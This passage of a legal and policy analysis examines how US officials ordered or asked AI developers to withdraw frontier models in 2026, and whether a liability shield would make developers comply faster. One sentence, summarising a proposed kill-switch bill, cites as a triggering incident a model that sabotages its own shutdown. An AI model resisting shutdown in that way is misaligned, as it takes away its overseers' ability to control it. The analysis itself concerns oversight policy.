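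Neither side mentioned lawsuits by customers. A cautious contracts lawyer would still have had no objection to waiting for the order, because Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits but do not mention government requests. No source suggests that this was why Anthropic waited, and disagreement with officials could also explain why a company would spend four hours asking for their evidence. Complying at once might not have prevented the order, since, according to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

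Anthropic switched both models off less than five hours after the order arrived. In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows fines of up to $1 million for each wilful violation and prison sentences of up to 20 years. Anthropic cut off its American customers and the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. Because refusing risked prison sentences and complying risked capped contract claims, we can infer little from Anthropic's choice about how a developer would weigh those claims against a mere request.

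### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the 2018 Act, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It lets the department notify an individual company that it needs a licence, through what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein explained, and it can send one without the public consultation that a new regulation requires.

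Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to the models to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including its own employees. This was not formally a ban, but it worked as one because Anthropic could not screen its users.

The order's main legal weakness is that it treats using a hosted model as an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who prompts Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. The department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

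The department could reply that foreign users can copy a hosted model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, yet the rule on deemed exports does not cover the compiled version.

The second weakness is that Lutnick applied the order's licence requirement to foreign nationals everywhere, although section 744.22 is about particular countries and military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

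The four House members asked whether the department had followed the 2018 Act's process for identifying emerging technologies, which involves other agencies and public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A court might well have struck the order down, at least for ordinary users. Even then, Anthropic would probably not have been liable to its customers, because the contract excuses for obeying an order also cover invalid orders.

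### How Anthropic got its models back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security specialists say no developer can currently build. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

Lutnick partly relented on June 26 in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On June 30, 18 days after the order, another letter ended the licence requirement for both models,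 according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a "fragile truce". According to Steptoe, Anthropic had agreed to look for security flaws in its models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. The Commerce Department's AI laboratory also tested a new safety filter for the model. A developer that has made concessions like these will find it harder to refuse the next request, even if no statute requires it to agree.

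Anthropic apologised to its customers on the evening of June 12 but did not mention refunds or credits, and none appear to have been reported since. Most customers would have had little to reclaim, because Fable 5 had been on sale for just over three days when it became unavailable, and Anthropic's other models kept working.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

One customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, sued the federal government in Washington, D.C., on June 23 and asked the court to set the order aside. Legion makes software that drafts documents for lawyers, and the order covered some of its developers because they are Canadians working in Canada. The company also said it would seek an injunction to stop officials from enforcing the order during the case, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The complaint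 described the harm to Legion as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", though the model had been available for only three days when Legion lost access.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion as telling the court that it had a "contractual right and license to access and use" Fable 5. Legion used this claim against the government, presumably to show that the order had injured it, though the same claim could have supported a breach-of-contract suit against Anthropic. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute and an emergency-powers law often used for sanctions, and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful decisions by federal agencies. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from controls under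 the emergency-powers law.

Legion had good reasons to leave Anthropic out of the case. It wanted the model back, and Anthropic could not lawfully give it to the Canadian developers while the order stood. Under Anthropic's standard terms, a claim for money would have gone to private arbitration, where Legion could not have recovered lost profits. Legion would also have been suing a supplier whose other models it still needed. The Administrative Procedure Act does not provide damages, but a company can do without them if it mainly wants an order lifted.

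The court never ruled on these arguments, so the department's claim that it can control access to a hosted model remains untested. Legion dropped the suit after the government lifted the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

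No lawsuit against Anthropic over the suspension appears to have become public, though claims in private arbitration would not appear in court records. Lawyers were willing to sue the company on behalf of subscribers within days of the shutdown. *Kahn v. Anthropic*, the proposed class action over usage limits, has since survived an early challenge. A magistrate judge narrowed the case but found the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*.

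### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relented on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. About 20 organisations got access, and OpenAI gave the government their names. In the announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes, OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step" and "the strongest path to broader availability" in the following weeks. It made the model generally available on July 9.

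The President's June 2 executive order had set up only voluntary cooperation. OpenAI complied with the White House request but objected to the arrangement as a long-term default, and Axios reported that the company considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

OpenAI gave up 13 days of general sales of its newest model without any legal protection or compensation, so the prospect of losing revenue does not always lead a developer to refuse. But OpenAI also had a good commercial reason to agree, because it wanted to launch within weeks and Fable 5, still offline under Lutnick's order, was an example of what might happen if it argued. Its agreement does not show how much the threat of an order contributed, or whether it would have accepted a six-month delay.

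Customer lawsuits played no visible part in the decision. They might have mattered if OpenAI had already sold access to the model with a fixed start date, but there are no reports that it had.

### The reported request to pause cryptography research

The third intervention is the hardest to reconstruct, because the government has not published a request and disputes reports that it made one. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reports that the administration then asked them to pause the work, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal it.

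*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a narrower version that the New York Times had published on December 3. In it, the NSA asked only OpenAI and Anthropic to stop, and wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The two reports also seem to differ on timing. VandeHei traced the private conversations back to the summer, while the Times placed the request a few weeks before its story. Both can be right if the companies reported their progress in the summer and the request followed in the autumn.

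It is not clear whether every company paused. In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that they said they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". The companies also wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause. That day, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praised cooperation between the companies and the government and reminded the companies of commitments they had made in what Clayton called the "White House Accord".

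Three days later the NSA disputed the reports, saying it was not slowing AI, Barrett reported. This does not fully settle the matter, because an agency could ask for tight control of one sensitive line of research and still sincerely believe it was not slowing AI. Two news organisations reported the request, citing unnamed sources, and no document has emerged to confirm or refute their accounts.

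No report mentions a legal basis for the request or a penalty for refusing it. Customers lost no service, but shareholders might conceivably have a complaint, since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, around the time of the reported request. An investor would have to show that a pause in one area of mathematics mattered to the value of the whole company, which seems unlikely.

A nonprofit ethics watchdog has sued the administration in Washington for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. If the watchdog wins, the records could show how often officials ask developers to hold back a model and how the developers reply.

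### The reasons the companies gave

No developer is on record citing the risk of lawsuits as a reason to hesitate in any of these cases. Anthropic objected to the evidence and warned that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It also objected to the process, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent procedure. OpenAI worried that repeated government reviews would become normal.

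Companies' public statements do not reliably reflect what their lawyers said in private. A company that markets itself as careful about safety would look bad if it admitted to leaving a dangerous model online because it feared refund claims. The known cases may also be unrepresentative. VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" during its unpublicised reviews, and almost nothing is known about how their developers responded.

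The public cases would also have given lawyers little to worry about. Fable 5 was three days old, the telecommunications firm was a single customer, and neither the GPT-5.6 request nor the cryptography request took away a service that customers already had. No company had to decide whether to comply with a mere request to switch off a model that thousands of businesses had relied on for months.

Customers may be better prepared for a dispute if a model is withdrawn again. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, published after the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every product that used the two models, including software that automatically switches to a developer's newest release. It also told them to record when they lost access and which model they used instead. The advice concerned export-control compliance, but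 a customer seeking damages for a later withdrawal would need much the same records.

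## Whether fear of lawsuits delays compliance

A developer that receives a government request to switch off its model can do so at once or leave it running until the government sends a written order. Waiting strengthens its defence against customers' claims, because the standard contract rules excuse a company that obeys an order but may not excuse one that agrees to a request. Waiting also has disadvantages, and a liability shield would speed up compliance only where fear of those claims is the deciding reason to wait.

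### Agreeing at once or waiting for an order

If the developer agrees at once, it loses revenue sooner and faces stronger claims from customers. If it waits, someone may use the model to cause harm in the meantime, and the victims may sue. Officials may also retaliate against a company that stalls.

Suppose the order will certainly arrive, and the model will return to service on the same date either way. Losses after the order arrives are then the same for both choices and cancel out. Agreeing at once is cheaper if

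*wR* + *C* < *wH* + *G*

where

- *w* is the number of days until the order arrives;
- *R* is the profit the company loses for each day the model is off, including profit from customers who leave for good;
- *C* is the extra amount it expects to pay customers because it acted on a request and not an order;
- *H* is the liability it expects for each day the model stays on, which is the daily chance of an attack that a withdrawal would have prevented, times the chance that the victims win, times their damages;
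- *G* is the expected cost of retaliation, such as a lost government contract.

A law that barred customers' claims would reduce *C* to zero without changing the other terms. It would therefore change the company's decision only if *wH* + *G* is between *wR* and *wR* + *C*.

An example with invented numbers shows when that happens. In the earlier example, customers' claims over an 18-day withdrawal came to about $30 million. If an order would cut those claims to $5 million, *C* is $25 million. Suppose also that the company loses $4 million of profit a day, that the order will take two days, and that stalling brings a 10 per cent chance of losing a $120 million contract.

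In the first case, the danger is minor and doubtful. Testers have found a jailbreak, but rival models give similar help without a jailbreak. The company estimates a one in 10,000 daily chance of a preventable attack, damages of $1 billion and a one-half chance that the victims would win, so *H* is $50,000. In the second case, testers have demonstrated a working attack on power-station software. The daily chance is one in 100, the damages are $10 billion and the victims' chance of winning is still one half, so *H* is $50 million.

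| Millions of dollars | Doubtful danger | Grave danger |
|---|---|---|
| Two days' lost profit | 8 | 8 |
| Extra customer claims | 25 | 25 |
| **Cost of agreeing at once** | **33** | **33** |
| Two days' liability for harm | 0.1 | 100 |
| Expected cost of retaliation | 12 | 12 |
| **Cost of waiting** | **12.1** | **112** |
| Cheaper choice | Wait | Agree |
| Cheaper choice with a shield | Agree | Agree |

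When the danger is grave, customers' claims hardly affect the company's decision. They would have to exceed $104 million, more than four times the estimate, before waiting for an order cost less than complying immediately. When the danger is doubtful, the company can save about $21 million if its lawyers reply "send us an order". A shield would lead the lawyers to advise immediate compliance instead, but only if the order were due within about three days. If it would take longer, the company would earn more by keeping the model on than it risks losing to retaliation, so it would wait even if no customer could sue.

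Even in the grave case, a company that expects the order within about seven hours is better off waiting for it, because an attack that soon is unlikely. Anthropic's four-hour wait on June 12 fits this pattern, though its dispute with officials over the evidence explains the wait just as well.

The inequality leaves out some of the danger because *H* includes only what a court would make the company pay, and most businesses that lose trade in a blackout could recover nothing. A company that considers only its own costs will therefore sometimes wait when the public would want it to act. But executives may care about deaths whether or not anyone can sue over them.

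### How long the wait can last

The delay lasts as long as the government takes to issue the order. In June, the Commerce Department took less than half a day because it could act by letter, whereas a new regulation would normally take months.

A company that won't comply without a legal order can wait indefinitely if no law authorises one. Export controls apply to foreign users, so they would be a poor basis for ordering a developer to cut off a model it offers only to Americans. The developer's lawyers could ask for an order knowing that officials might never find a statute to support it. Qwest asked the NSA for legal papers in 2001, did not get them, and never had to hand over its customers' records.

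A developer that waits also risks an order that goes well beyond what officials first had in mind. The June order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A developer that engages with a request can offer something narrower, such as a filter on one capability. A company that expects a broad order should add the difference between the order and the narrower measure to *G*, which makes an early agreement more attractive.

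### What product recalls show

Companies often recall dangerous products without being ordered to, and mostly without immunity. People already injured by the product can still sue, as can owners seeking compensation for its lost value. If fear of lawsuits were enough to stop companies from acting, these voluntary recalls would be rare.

Safety recalls are common. Manufacturers carried out 997 recalls of vehicles, tyres, child seats and other equipment in 2025, covering 31.3 million items, according to the *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. The agency classes 874 of them as uninfluenced by its own work. The other 123 averaged about 128,000 items each, against fewer than 18,000 for the uninfluenced ones, and made up half of all items recalled. From 2005 to 2025, 86 per cent of recalls were uninfluenced, but they accounted for only 56 per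 cent of the items.

Companies may act on their own when a recall is cheap and need outside pressure when it is expensive. The same figures could also result if the regulator concentrates on defects that affect many vehicles. The counts exclude defects that companies never reported, and they don't show how long a company knew about a problem before it acted.

Recalls are also less voluntary than "uninfluenced" suggests. A carmaker must tell the regulator about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. For most household products, the Consumer Product Safety Commission requires a report within 24 hours, and its staff advise companies "when in doubt, report". Companies can be penalized for reporting late, but no comparable federal law requires an AI developer to withdraw a dangerous model.

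The CPSC treats fear of lawsuits as a cause of delay. Its staff can make a preliminary determination that a product has a defect serious enough to create a substantial hazard, and an injured customer's lawyer would want that document as evidence. According to an archived version of the CPSC's *Fast Track Recall Program* page, some businesses worry about this finding because of product-liability suits, and staff do not make it if the company stops selling the product immediately and is ready to begin a recall within 20 working days. The scheme was formerly called the "No Preliminary Determination" programme, according to *Fast Track Product Recall Program*, a letter to manufacturers (Schoem, 1998).

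*Safe at Home* (2024), a review by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, found that more than half of the commission's recalls went through the fast track and that some companies delayed for months or years. The fast track's popularity does not prove that its legal benefit makes companies act faster, because the companies that join may be those with simple, undisputed defects. The commission can also be slow. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that it was not following its own procedures for prioritizing new cases by risk.

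A developer would have mixed feelings about a similar offer. An official's written finding of danger helps it answer customers who complain about the shutdown, but anyone the model has already injured can use the same document against the developer.

The recall in the Eighth Circuit case *Kehm v. the Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (1983) most resembles the official's evening call. Patricia Kehm died of toxic shock syndrome on September 6, 1980, four days after she began using Procter & Gamble's Rely tampons. The company had learned on August 21 of a Minnesota study that linked Rely to the illness. The federal Center for Disease Control reported the same link on September 19, and the company took Rely off the market three days later. Kehm's family presented evidence that the Food and Drug Administration had recommended the withdrawal, while the company maintained that it had acted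 voluntarily.

Procter & Gamble had no immunity. It recorded a $75 million charge for losses from the withdrawal, and the jury awarded the Kehms $300,000, while other families were also suing. Withdrawing the product quickly helped the company in court. The Eighth Circuit held that the company had not been reckless, because it acted within three months of the first public-health report linking tampons to the illness, and that the judge therefore should not have let the jury consider punitive damages.

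The case supports the prediction that companies act quickly on a grave danger once the evidence is strong. It is weaker evidence about customers' claims, because someone who has bought a dangerous product usually wants the manufacturer to take it back, whereas a business that has built its software on an AI model wants the model to stay available. Recalls therefore show more about how companies weigh lost sales and injury suits than about *C*.

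Recalls take time partly for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. In 79 per cent of vehicle recalls between 2021 and 2025, the final repair was available within two months of the manufacturer's report to NHTSA, but those recalls covered only 53 per cent of the recalled vehicles. In 41 recalls, the repair took more than a year to become available. The agency notes that problems with the design, manufacture or supply of parts can delay a repair. A developer that hosts its own model needs no parts to switch it off, so any delay would come almost entirely from deciding whether to do so.

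### Rule 407 and its limits

American evidence law already includes a rule meant to keep fear of lawsuits from delaying safety measures. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning by citing a later measure that would have made the injury less likely.

The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. The first is that a company that makes a change after an accident has not admitted fault, because it may simply have learned something. The committee quoted a Victorian judge who rejected the idea that because the world "gets wiser as it gets older", it must have been foolish before. The second reason, which the committee found more impressive, is that the law should encourage companies to make things safer, or at least not discourage them.

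The rule has exceptions that a developer could easily trigger. A plaintiff may use the measure to contradict a witness, or to prove that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. During the *Kehm* trial, Procter & Gamble pointed out at least four times that its withdrawal was voluntary. The family could then respond with evidence of the FDA's recommendation, and of the company's request that the disease centre leave Rely's name out of its study. A developer that emphasises its public spirit to a jury could face similar rebuttal evidence.

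Courts also distinguish between voluntary and compulsory measures. In *O'Dell v. Hercules* (1990), residents near an Arkansas chemical plant wanted to show that the manufacturer Hercules had later diverted its waste water away from a creek. The Eighth Circuit upheld the exclusion of that evidence because Hercules had acted voluntarily, but it recognised an exception for measures that a government authority requires. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho applied the exception to new labels that the Environmental Protection Agency had required for a DuPont weedkiller.

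A developer that waits for an order probably gives up little protection. *Required Remedial Measures*, a section of a legal treatise, points out that judges can still exclude evidence of a compulsory measure under another rule, since obeying the government is not clearly an admission of fault.

Nobody seems to know whether the rule changes what companies do. Harvard's *The Aluminum Gear Box*, a discussion of evidence law, notes that neither side of the debate has data on its effect. Courts have also applied the rule inconsistently. JD Supra describes a 2010 case in which an appeals court excluded evidence of a Harley-Davidson recall, while another had admitted evidence of a walking cane recall in 1992. Many state courts do not apply such a rule to product-liability claims. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defective Logic* (2025), written by lawyers who defend manufacturers, plaintiffs still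 treat a recall as conclusive proof of a defect. Managers who have read about such cases may doubt that the rule will protect them.

The rule has a more basic gap when a company withdraws an AI model. It helps the company against people the model injured before the shutdown, but not against customers who sue over the shutdown itself. Those customers claim that the withdrawal breached their contracts, so no rule of evidence can keep it out of the case.

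### The General Motors ignition switch

The inequality treats the company as one person who knows all the facts. At General Motors (GM), fear of litigation helped keep the facts from the people who needed them. GM fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. GM linked the fault to at least 54 frontal crashes and more than a dozen deaths, but it did not begin a recall until February 2014, more than a decade after an engineer approved the switch.

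GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told senators that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. The team found that engineers had known about the stalling from the start but did not realise in 2004 and 2005 that it disabled the airbags. They therefore treated it as an inconvenience and debated whether a repair was worth the money.

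Several of the report's findings concern employees' fear of putting things in writing. In 2008 GM trained employees to choose their words with future lawsuits in mind, writing "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to extracts in Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*. Valukas could not find a lawyer who had given such an instruction. The belief had spread from one employee to the next, and many meetings left no clear record of what anyone had decided. Product investigators also removed the word "stall" from a bulletin about the fault, CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reported.

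GM's lawyers began to see accidents and claims related to the switch in early 2006, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers. By 2011, outside counsel had warned GM that it might have to pay punitive damages for leaving the problem alone for so long. The legal department knew that *H* in the inequality was high, but the in-house lawyers did not tell the general counsel. The committee that decided on recalls did not meet about the switch until December 2013. Its members received no information about deaths, and they took roughly six more weeks to act.

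Valukas attributed the delay more to the engineers' misunderstanding and a general lack of urgency than to fear of litigation. One engineer also misled the investigation for years. He had authorised a stronger switch in 2006 without giving it a new part number, and later denied having changed it.

A lawsuit exposed the change in 2013, when an expert working for a victim's lawyer took two switches apart and compared them, which GM's own investigators had not done. GM still took another ten months to recall the cars. In May 2014 it agreed to pay a $35 million civil penalty for reporting the defect late, and by 2017 its penalties and settlements had reached about $2.5 billion. A shield broad enough to stop injury suits might have reassured the people who were afraid to take notes, but it could also have kept the change from being discovered.

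An AI developer has only a few hours to decide whether to comply with an emergency request, so the engineer who can tell whether a jailbreak works must be able to write "this is dangerous" to the chief executive that evening. A lawyer worried about later injury suits may advise the engineer to phone instead and use milder words. A shield limited to customers' claims would not change that advice, because the email would be useful mainly to victims suing the company.

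### Ranking the causes of delay

The table below compares fear of customers' claims with other reasons for delay. It uses the invented company from the first example and assumes its model stays off for 18 days, at a cost of $4 million a day. The amounts overlap, so they can't be added together, and the order of the reasons is a judgement.

| Cause of delay | Size in the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
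| Doubt about the evidence | Cuts expected liability from $50 million a day to $50,000 | GM's engineers, and Anthropic's objections in June |
| Lost revenue | $72 million | Procter & Gamble's $75 million charge |
| Rivals who stay on the market | Another $72 million, if they double the daily loss | Anthropic's objection that other models could find the same flaws |
| Inability to restrict only some users | $65 million of the lost revenue, if officials are worried about a tenth of the business | Anthropic's worldwide shutdown |
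| Distrust of officials' motives | $72 million, if agreeing leads to one more such request | Both developers' complaints about the review process |
| Customers' claims | $25 million | No developer has cited them publicly |

Doubt about the evidence comes first because it affects *H*, the only term that can outweigh all the others. When a company does not believe the official, *H* is close to zero and the other terms favour delay. Officials can also reduce doubt more easily than any other cause, by showing the developer's engineers the test results on the first call.

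Lost revenue exceeds the extra customer claims after little more than six days. A company that expects to be offline for a weekend may worry about its contracts, but over a month it would lose more in revenue than in claims, and a liability shield does not replace that revenue.

Competitors weaken the company's reasons to comply because they take customers who may not return and give attackers an alternative. If half of the attackers would switch to a rival's model, withdrawing the company's own model prevents only half as much harm. The company would still agree to withdraw it in the grave case, but in a closer case competition could lead it to refuse.

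Complying costs a developer more if it can't identify the users officials are worried about. In the example, a developer that can identify them may be able to cut off only those users, at a cost of $400,000 a day, while one that can't must shut out everyone, at a cost of $4 million. Better customer records would remove most of that difference without any change in the law.

Distrust is the hardest cause of delay to quantify. A developer may accept that this danger is real and still fear that officials will return with weaker evidence, or that they are favouring a competitor. Threatening retaliation gets faster agreement now, but it probably deepens the distrust that slows compliance with the next request.

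Customers' claims rank last because standard contracts keep them small, but they would rank higher for a developer whose largest customers had negotiated high liability caps. Legal risk would rank first if officials asked several developers to withdraw their models together and the arrangement looked like an agreement between competitors. A one-in-ten chance of paying the $2.7 billion in antitrust damages from the earlier example would add $270 million to the expected cost of agreeing, making it cheaper to wait for an order even when the danger is grave.

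## How a shield for AI withdrawals could be written

Customers' claims are probably one of the smaller reasons a company would delay withdrawing a model, but Congress could remove them with a short statute. It can't do the same for doubtful evidence or lost revenue. By early December 2026 members of Congress had proposed several laws that would let officials stop a dangerous model. Two House bills from July would heavily penalise a company that disobeys, but their emergency provisions wouldn't protect a complying company from claims by its customers.

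### What the bills would do for a company that complies

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". A developer that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, though asking would not suspend the order, and 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. The bill contains no immunity, no indemnity and no compensation for customers. A developer that obeyed would rely on the ordinary contract excuses for government orders, which should protect it. The bill would require the developer to tell users about the order, which would help it meet the notice requirement in section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code.

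The bill probably wouldn't cover the official's evening call about power stations, because the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred outside structured testing. Examples include a model that sabotages its own shutdown, or one whose unintended conduct kills ten people or causes $100 million of damage. A tester's finding that a model could help attackers is not such an incident. The bill's sponsors present it as a response to the June shutdown, when the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). But researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by testing the model, so Homeland Security might have had no power to act on it beyond making a request.

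The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) fits the call better. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, such as helping with a cyberattack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, before completing the written findings. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison. Section 8, which contains these powers, gives a complying developer no defence against claims by its customers. The bill's preemption clause leaves generally applicable state law in force, including contract law.

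Section 8 could even hurt a developer that agrees to an informal request. It would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could act to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and any other action with that purpose or effect would be unenforceable. A customer's lawyer would argue that the official had no authority to make the request and that the developer should have known this. The developer would answer that the section doesn't apply to requests, because they were never enforceable. A court could accept either reading.

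The July text does give strong immunity to auditors, the private organisations it would license to assess the largest developers' safety practices. Nobody could sue a licensed auditor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents until the judge had ruled on a motion to dismiss. A shield for withdrawals could use the same procedural rules.

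*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, although most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

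The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability would raise the expected cost of leaving some dangerous models online, which would encourage compliance even without a shield. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as "targeted" and promises due process.

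Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have applied to models that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The government would have had to show a court that the risk was imminent. A court order would give a company a strong justification to show customers, but it takes time to get. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

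Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the request is in effect an order. The Act does not bar customers from bringing claims over a withdrawal. Those claims depend on the contract and national law.

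### When protection should begin

A shield has to specify whose request triggers its protection. Lawfare's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) criticises lawmakers for leaving it unclear who would trigger a kill switch. If any federal official's request were enough, a developer could act on the first call it received. But a White House aide could then take a product off the market without senior approval, and developers would find it harder to recognise an impostor. If only a cabinet secretary could make the request, staff might spend hours trying to reach one.

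A reasonable compromise is to authorize only the Secretaries of Commerce and Homeland Security and one Senate-confirmed deputy for each to make requests, with a duty desk that developers can call back. White House officials would then have to persuade one of these four people to make the request.

Drafters must next decide whether a telephone call is enough to trigger the shield. If the law required a signed document before the shutdown, lawyers would wait for it, and a shield should prevent that delay. Federal wiretap law allows investigators to begin an emergency wiretap at once if they apply for a court order within 48 hours. A shield could similarly require officials to confirm an oral request in writing within 24 hours.

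Officials might never confirm a phone request in writing. If the developer then lost all protection, its lawyers would refuse to let it act on a call. If it kept the protection indefinitely, officials would have no reason to write anything down. The law could protect the first 24 hours whether or not written confirmation arrives, and the time after that only if it does. The developer could prove that the call took place by emailing a summary to the duty desk before switching off the model.

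Congress could also limit the shield to orders. This is the strongest alternative, because a provisional order like the one in the July FRONTIER Act could reach a developer within hours and would come with reasons, a hearing and eventual court review. A shield for requests would let officials avoid these safeguards. However, an order requires a legal basis, which officials may lack when a real danger falls outside the statute's definition. An early request also leaves room to negotiate a narrower measure, such as a filter. The best course is therefore probably to protect requests briefly. The shield could last seven days, with one renewal, after which the government would have to issue an order or let the model return.

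Critics could object that a shield for requests helps officials disguise coercion as consent. Officials can use the written confirmation to disclose any penalty they have mentioned and to state that the developer may refuse. The law can also forbid agencies to withhold contracts as punishment for a refusal. Neither measure would do much about an unspoken threat, since developers remember what happened to Anthropic in June. The shield might also make refusal harder. A company that distrusts a request can now politely say that its lawyers are worried about customers suing, but with the shield, it would have to tell the official that it doesn't believe the evidence.

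Officials could also use requests to punish a company they dislike. Limiting the shield to serious and immediate dangers would help, as would letting customers challenge a request in court. Legion LegalTech could sue over the June order because the order was a formal government decision. A court might well dismiss a similar suit over a request made by telephone, reasoning that the official had made no decision and that the developer had chosen to act. The shield should therefore give both the developer and its users a right to have a court review the request.

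### Which claims the shield should bar

The shield should cover partial withdrawals, such as blocking some users or disabling a capability, as well as full shutdowns. Protecting only full shutdowns would encourage developers to choose the measure that hurts the most customers. The shield also has to allow for a developer that, like Anthropic in June, can't separate the users officials are worried about from everyone else, so it could extend to any wider shutdown the developer could not reasonably avoid. Customers would object that this rewards developers for keeping poor records, so after a year or two large developers might reasonably be expected to know who their users are.

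Businesses further down the supply chain also need protection. If the billing company's software stops working, hospitals may sue it even though it never spoke to the official. A cloud company that resells the model is in a similar position. Extending the shield to these businesses would cost the government nothing, but it would shift the loss to their customers, such as the hospitals.

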